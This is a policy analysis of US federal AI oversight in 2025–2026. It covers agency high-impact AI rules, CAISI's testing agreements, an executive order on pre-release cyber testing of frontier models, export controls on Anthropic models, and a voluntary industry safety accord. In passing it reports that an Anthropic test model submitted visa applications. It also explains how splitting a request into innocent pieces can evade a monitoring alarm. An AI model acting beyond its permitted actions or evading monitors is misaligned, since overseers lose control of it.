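Changing the label is much more common. In the consolidated inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.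 Another 175 kept a high-risk label, and eight gained one.

Some of these decisions are probably right. An employee who drafts emails with Copilot is not usually deciding anyone's rights. But the test is hard to apply when AI informs a human decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. If a system ranks 500 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the manager makes every hiring decision, but the ranking has largely ruled out the other 480.

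In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so whether a hiring tool counts as high-impact now depends largely on whether it supports a decision or is a principal basis for it. Reclassifying a tool as not high-impact also releases the agency from all seven practices at once, with no yearly certification, so an official who wants to avoid the requirements has little reason to request a waiver.

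### What inspectors found

Since the deadline, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration has examined five deployed high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its work, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data.

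In its reply of 21 September 2026, the IRS promised to complete the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using any system that lacked an assessment, unless it had a waiver. The inspector general instead recommended proper assessments and standard checks on data, and the IRS agreed. This is a sensible way to get the paperwork done, but it treats the deadline as a target rather than a requirement. IRS research managers said that, as of July, the Treasury Department had given them no guidance on implementing the memorandum.

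Five systems at one agency are too few to show how the rest of the government is doing, but they do show why someone should check inventories against records. Inventories can also be incomplete, and inspectors who start from an incomplete one will miss the unreported systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS had left some uses of AI out of its inventory. In an earlier review of inventories for fiscal year 2022, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies.

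GAO also concluded in March 2026 that OMB's guidance did not fully address the main privacy risks of AI, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*. GAO asked OMB to give agencies examples of those risks and further guidance, including on how to audit models that contain sensitive information.

Homeland Security has loosened its own rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a directive the department revised in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. One prohibition stops staff from relying solely on AI to arrest someone or deny them benefits. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy, so OMB's minimum practices still apply. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*,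 Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. A department can reasonably relax rules it wrote for itself, but these waivers have fewer safeguards than OMB requires when an agency waives a minimum practice.

### Reaching vendors through contracts

OMB's memoranda bind agencies, but agencies depend heavily on outside firms. Contractors were involved in developing 72 per cent of the deployed systems whose developer is identified in the 2025 inventory, according to Brookings. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model must test the system from outside, either by querying the service or by sending the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second method works only if the vendor cooperates, which the agency can require in the contract.

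OMB issued a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, in April 2025. M-25-21 itself advises agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission, and to keep evaluating systems after buying them. The law firm PilieroMazza told contractors to find out whether the high-impact requirements apply to their contracts. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggled to determine when in the purchasing process to do the risk and impact assessments.

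A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, has a clearer penalty. Any new solicitation for a large language model must require the model to be truthful and ideologically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. OMB wants agencies to be able to terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard language for these terms. The terms concern political bias more than safety, but an agency could also require vendors to repair models that fail a security test, with the same penalty for refusing.

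GSA, which also buys for much of the government, has written its own clause. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026 and includes changes that some industry groups requested. GSA issued it as a "deviation", an approved departure from the usual purchasing regulation, so GSA did not have to amend the regulation first. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some people who had commented on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

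A contract covers only what the government buys. Suppose the Labor Department buys a tool that removes personal details from documents, and the vendor built the tool on a frontier model that it also sells to the public. The department can require tests of the tool and stop paying if the tool fails. It can't set requirements for the public version of the model, or for the vendor's next model, unless the vendor agrees to broader terms.

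A vendor can also refuse the terms. Government Executive reports that Anthropic would not allow its AI to be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, the administration ordered agencies to drop its contracts and software. Anthropic's Claude models had appeared 25 times in the inventory. Anthropic lost federal customers, but the order did not require it to change a model or its terms of use. Here the vendor insisted on limits and the government used its buying power against them. Procurement enforces the buyer's requirements, which may or may not raise safety standards.

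### Does control from outside the agency help?

Minimum standards should be easier to enforce in information security than in facility security. CISA can issue a directive without an agency's vote and look for weaknesses without its permission. If the agency says it has no money, OMB can change its technology budget. Facility security committees have no one above them with comparable powers.

OMB has used much less of this authority for AI. It could probably use its budget powers against an agency that ignored M-25-21, because section 11303 covers information technology in general. But neither FedScoop nor ExecutiveGov reports that OMB cut any agency's funds or ordered a system turned off after the deadline. OMB also wants to accelerate the use of AI, a goal stated in the memorandum's title, so it will be reluctant to punish agencies for adopting AI carelessly.

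The deadline still seems to have had some effect. Veterans Affairs completed its compliance fields for 90 systems, and several agencies retired systems or updated their inventories around that time. One likely reason is that compliance costs little compared with $1.8 million windows. An impact assessment mostly takes staff time, and an agency that cannot complete one can turn the system off without asking anyone else to share the cost.

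The arrangement is stronger than one that relies on consent, mainly because someone outside the agency could intervene, though there is little sign so far that anyone has. Its biggest weakness is that agencies are free to decide which systems count as high-impact. OMB could address this without a new law or more money. It can already ask for the written reasons behind all 110 decisions that a presumed high-impact system was not high-impact, and it could start with those about systems used in law enforcement.

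## Federal testing of frontier models before release

The White House can give orders to federal agencies, but it usually has to persuade private AI developers. In June 2026 the Trump administration tried both persuasion and compulsion. On 2 June the president issued an order inviting developers to let officials examine their most capable models before other organisations received them. On 12 June the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, which then went offline. The order gave no role to CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing such models, and CAISI had little influence on the export controls.

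### What CAISI's agreements require

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is part of NIST and made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. These gave NIST access to the two companies' major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

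The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since developers took part voluntarily. Its main work is still testing how much models could help people plan cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons.

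On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their existing agreements. Tom's Hardware counts these five companies as all the major American laboratories, although the list omits Meta. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

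According to the announcement, CAISI can test models before and after release, do research with the developers, and work in classified facilities. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do, not just how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes.

The only repairs the announcement mentions are "voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at the frontier companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. A developer that stops sending models faces no statutory penalty.

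CAISI is also small. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that the government spread over two years. CAISI nevertheless has a good reputation for technical skill. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI.

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House removed him after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent head in November,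 according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Meanwhile, the administration restricted what CAISI could publish. A source told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements shortly after posting it because the White House was still working out its own policy. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Testing continued, but publication was the closest thing CAISI had to a sanction, since a developer might fix a dangerous model to avoid a bad public report. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

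### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order of 2 June grew out of the alarm over Mythos. In April, a preview of the model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not patched. Officials first discussed having the Pentagon test only those AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

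By May the White House had drafted an order with a 90-day review period for frontier models, but Trump abandoned it that month. Accounts conflict on whether the review was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the testing as mandatory, while Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a voluntary review. There may have been several drafts, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* refers to an early, unsigned version that would have made vetting mandatory.

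The final order deals with frontier models in section 3, which divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | The Secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director) |
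| Determine which models are "covered" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the War Department |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three secretaries | AI developers, and the same advisers as for the benchmark |
| Select "trusted partners" for early access | Developers and the government together | Nobody else named |

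A company developing the water-utility model may ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities reach a classified threshold. The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA's director decides. It first tells the agencies to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean deciding where the threshold lies or which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

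The company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These might be banks or utilities that want to find the holes in their own systems before attackers do. There is no minimum period. In the Federal Register text, the period ends when the first partner gets the model, which can be much earlier than public release, though some press summaries, including Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), count back from public release. Anthropic released Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced an expansion to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Under the order's timetable, officials would have had their access period before the first 50 organisations got the model.

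Suppose government testers find the attack on the water utility. The order lets officials share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", but it does not require them to ask for a repair or the developer to make one. It also does not postpone the release, so the developer could release the model the next morning without violating the order.

Under another part of the order, the Treasury is to form a clearinghouse that finds and checks vulnerabilities in the software attackers target and coordinates the distribution of patches. The water utility, for example, could get a patch for its pump controls, which would help even if the attacker used a different model. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

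Section 3 is also narrower than CAISI's testing, which covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyber capabilities. The section's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not reach a threshold based on it. The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent. Since July, that director has also been CAISI's acting head. Transformer mentions reports that CAISI would still play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards.

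### A framework for invited companies

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Later reports of an on-time finish are based on this statement, which outsiders cannot check because the White House has not published the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not tell Axios what the framework contains or when companies would start using it.

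The next day, White House staff went through it with invited companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia as sending representatives, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds Microsoft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both may be right if the companies agreed privately, but in that case outsiders don't know what they agreed to.

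Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies were not shown the rules. Sources could not tell Axios whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners, and the European Union declined to comment.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who spoke anonymously to Axios. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, which would involve officials from several agencies, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to those planned for release.

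That last request makes the tests more realistic, because developers can change a model a good deal in the final weeks of training. It also leaves less time to fix any problems the tests find. If a developer submits a nearly finished model 30 days before its partners expect it, and learns of the water-utility problem on day 20, it has ten days to find a remedy, test it and check that it has not broken anything else.

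The closed-source condition leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. This is a large gap because users can run an open model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Foreign developers are also largely outside the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese open models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

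CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The government responded with 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly".

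It is therefore hard to say whether the framework has worked. The Associated Press did not name any model that had gone through federal testing in its November account of the process. Developers may have submitted several models and repaired them all without telling anyone, or submitted none.

In late September, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations on issues including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Those recommendations are therefore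 due early in 2027. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the testing centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

The centre still issues some guidance under its new name. NIST lists a document on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents while they train and evaluate models. This may help developers, but it does not replace the missing reports, because general advice does not show how a particular model performed.

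### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory government approval of models before release, his administration barred non-U.S. citizens from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export rules can apply to people inside the United States because the Commerce Department treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. A company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to block all of them, which is probably why the ban took the models offline.

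The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, it resulted from a "war of influence" among people close to the president. They included chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Howard Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department, apparently had less influence than some of the others.

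CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly gave or received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Neither the test nor the briefing appears to have affected the outcome much. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House first responded, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The department later rescinded the directive.

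The legal basis was export control, but neither Transformer nor the Congressional Research Service identifies the provision the department used, any conditions on which it let Anthropic restore access, or any test that the models failed. The government could restrict access and penalize disobedience, but it had no public standard for how dangerous a model had to be before it would be restricted, or for what fixes would be enough to lift the restriction.

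Such a text would also have been useful to companies other than Anthropic. If the government had said, for example, that a model must not complete a specified kind of attack more than once in 100 attempts, OpenAI and Google could have tested their models against the same limit. They could learn from the June directive only that the government might intervene.

According to Transformer, the administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and CAISI again played only a peripheral role. Transformer does not give the dates of the delay or identify a legal power behind it. OpenAI may have agreed to wait, which would fit the voluntary approach, or it may have expected worse consequences if it refused. Outsiders have no good way to tell which, because the government published neither a request nor an order.

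### Speed, secrecy and goodwill

The main argument for a short, voluntary review is that it takes developers little time. Federal News Network reported that Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because laboratories could do the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He said government lawyers had assured him that the 30 days were calendar days. He also expected the review to apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities, not to minor updates, although the order does not guarantee this.

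A long review also has a safety drawback, because utilities and banks cannot use a model to find their own weaknesses while officials are holding it. If other laboratories are close behind, attackers may soon have a comparable model. But the Congressional Research Service warned that a short review might not give testers enough time to identify the risks. It also said that testing would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models narrowly.

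There are sound reasons to classify the benchmark. A published list of the attacks that a new model can carry out would help attackers, and published test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons don't explain why the public cannot read the rules on confidentiality, the review procedure or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order does not classify the framework, but when Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

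Outsiders with security clearances could check the government's work even on the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise is in a position to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. The review would take longer and cost more, but officials would still make the final decision.

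This criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that a standard needs one body to draft and enforce it. The NSA already does much of the drafting and checking, if the Federation reads the order correctly, but the result is not a binding standard. An outside assessor would make the measurements more trustworthy, but the developer could still ignore them.

Defenders of voluntary testing can also point to the developers' cooperation. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, a respectable number for an office of its size, and companies have given it unreleased models with their safeguards removed. A company under legal compulsion might provide only what the statute requires. But a statute could also require models without safeguards, and voluntary cooperation is least reliable when it matters most, when testers want a change that would cost the developer a great deal of money.

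It is also doubtful that the cooperation is entirely voluntary. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Developers have good reason to want that, since the government is a large customer and administers export controls. In March the Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using its technology. After the June directive, an invitation from the same administration would have been harder to decline.

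Critics who call the framework too weak and critics who call it too strong can therefore both be right. It cannot guarantee that a developer fixes a dangerous model, because it does not require this. But it may give officials too much power over a company that has fallen out with the White House, because officials who help choose trusted partners can favour one developer's customers over another's. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that such arrangements could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. A published standard with a right of appeal would help with both problems, because a favoured company would have to meet the limit and a disfavoured one could show that it had.

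The testing centre's new reporting line to the White House raises the same difficulty. The Associated Press found that some people hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. The White House has so far given them little reason to think otherwise. It removed one director over his former employer and stopped the public reports.

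Even if Congress gave CAISI the power to fail a model, deciding what counts as failing would still be a technical problem. Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. Testers used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now need to examine every step, because an agent can book the right flight and do something harmful on the way.

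### Britain's better-funded institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot order a developer to change a model either. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press gives a funding ratio of eight to one, but it counts only the $10 million that CAISI receives each year, not the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million.

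The difference seems to show in the results. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models' abilities and the tests run on them, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is suggestive, but developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported problems they left out. The two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and they have tested a model together before its release.

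AISI also has better connections inside its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators. AISI has no legal powers, but its findings can reach officials who do. In the United States, the equivalent officials were involved in June 2026, but CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on them.

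More money would probably help CAISI find more problems, and a few permanent channels for reporting to agencies with enforcement powers would make its findings harder to overlook. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what AISI does, especially because the frontier laboratories are American. But AISI depends on the consent of those same developers. If one of them refused to fix the water-utility model, AISI could warn the developer, ministers and the utility, but the developer could still release the model.

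## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised President Trump that they would monitor their own frontier models, have outside auditors check the monitoring, and fix any problems found. The promise to fix problems goes further than CAISI's testing agreements, which leave a developer free to ignore a bad result. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies choose the auditors and write the standards.

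### One page, four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of commitments and one page of signatures. It is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Trump's co-signers as the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

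The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they describe.

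The outside auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose the developer of the water-utility model installs an alarm that goes off when a user asks for a complete attack plan. If a user asks for the plan in ten innocent-looking pieces and the alarm doesn't go off, the auditor could still truthfully report that it works as designed. To identify this gap, the auditor would need a standard for how much help the model may give an attacker, which the Accord does not provide.

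The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Business Standard notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its board, and nothing in the published wording requires the company to show the auditors' findings to the government or the public. A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the Accord.

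The companies therefore hold most of the five powers. They draft the standards, because they have promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". Each company decides whether to adopt them, and checks its compliance using its own staff and an auditor it pays. It doesn't need a waiver, since it can change its controls without permission. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so if anyone has the power to impose sanctions, it is someone outside the Accord.

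### The promises of 2023

President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Every signatory of the new Accord except xAI had joined one of those rounds, and the commitments already included outside testing before release. Three years later, Business Standard found that frontier companies still did much of their own testing and safety evaluation.

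The earlier promises had some effect. Under Biden, the companies agreed to share details of their models with the new testing office in the Commerce Department, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But only OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the office in 2024, and Google DeepMind followed almost two years later. So companies that had made similar public promises accepted quite different amounts of outside scrutiny.

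Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as the weakest institutional design. He includes them because they govern the most capable systems in practice. He also warns against blaming the technology for this weakness, since the commitments may be voluntary only because the laboratories designed them that way.

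### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the signing. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that its leader is Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

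According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day deadline for its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. According to press accounts of the charter, it will cover risks to cybersecurity and civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the dangers of too much regulation. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

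The White House released no official details of the Force's powers when Trump announced it, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The charter has the group prepare recommendations on legislation, according to press descriptions. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Force seems to be an ordinary interagency body, with no power of its own to issue a binding standard or punish a company. Ferguson can open an investigation, but he does so as head of the FTC.

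The Force has nevertheless sounded like a regulator. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October its leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Yet the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and the Accord sets no timetable for notifying the government of an incident, so companies may not know when a notification counts as delayed.

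Michael has the job of answering that. He is developing a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). At a meeting on 12 November, he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Force may also recommend that Congress make reporting compulsory.

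Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model from the SEC, which oversees a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. That body is powerful because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. An AI company expelled from a voluntary organisation could keep selling its models.

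### The first deadlines

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the Accord's promises. SpaceX, xAI's parent, attended in its place. In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, Faisal (2026) describes some of what remains undecided.

| Layer | Target | Still undecided |
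|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls must be fully working, and which "critical areas" they must cover |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | How independent it must be of the managers who release models |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December | When the first audit must be finished, and who will see it |
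| Board committee | Meet by 31 January to review compliance | What follows if it finds that the company has not complied |

These dates are an improvement, because outsiders can at least ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the sequence is awkward, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The phrase "minimum internal standards" is also a problem because it allows six companies to have six different minimums.

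Faisal reports that the companies will now communicate with the Force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. This should make it easier to agree on a common minimum. It also means that government officials will hear from the industry through a body the industry runs.

### Enforcing a voluntary promise

No law requires a company to follow the Accord, but a company can break the law by misleading people about whether it does. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. The agency has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies no law required them to publish.

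The easiest case for the FTC would be a false statement of fact. It could probably act if a developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the developer had not hired one. A promise to have "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, because the word has no fixed meaning. The December dates help less than they might, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept its promise.

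Even a successful case might lead to only a modest sanction. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order that requires the company to stop and may also require years of outside assessments. If the company then violates the order, the FTC can seek large civil penalties. An order against the developer of the water-utility model could be more useful than the Accord because it would be legally binding and specific to that company. But the FTC would first need to find a deceptive statement, and a developer could avoid making one by promising very little.

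The FTC and the SEC are among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. As vice chair of the Force, Ferguson helps put the Accord into practice, and as chairman of the FTC he would help decide whether to pursue a signatory for deceiving the public about it. He will be well informed, but may not be eager to show that the president's agreement has failed.

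The SEC and investors who lost money can also sue under securities law, which prohibits knowingly or recklessly making materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. This covers private companies raising money as well as listed ones such as Meta and Nvidia. Here too, a company is safer making vague promises about the future than specific claims about the present, and careful warnings to investors can protect it further. These suits are meant to protect people who bought shares, so a dangerous model that caused investors no loss would probably not support one.

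The board committee could matter more than it appears to. Directors who have received an auditor's report about a serious weakness can't easily claim they didn't know about it. Shareholders may sue directors who consciously ignore such warnings, though these suits are difficult to win. The committee's power also depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace directors who insisted on delaying a model. A large customer, such as a bank, has a simpler option. It can write the audit into its contract and refuse to buy without seeing the results.

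### Competitors writing standards together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Crowell & Moring warns that the Accord's promise to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

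The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. A shared test of how well models can attack computer networks would help customers compare products, and courts generally judge such standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. An agreement that nobody will release a more capable model before June looks more like manufacturers agreeing to limit production. The companies might have good safety reasons for waiting, but American courts have been reluctant to accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

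Companies can also use a genuine safety standard to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical conduit were not immune from antitrust liability for packing a standards association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. Frontier developers could do something similar by agreeing on an audit that a start-up could not afford.

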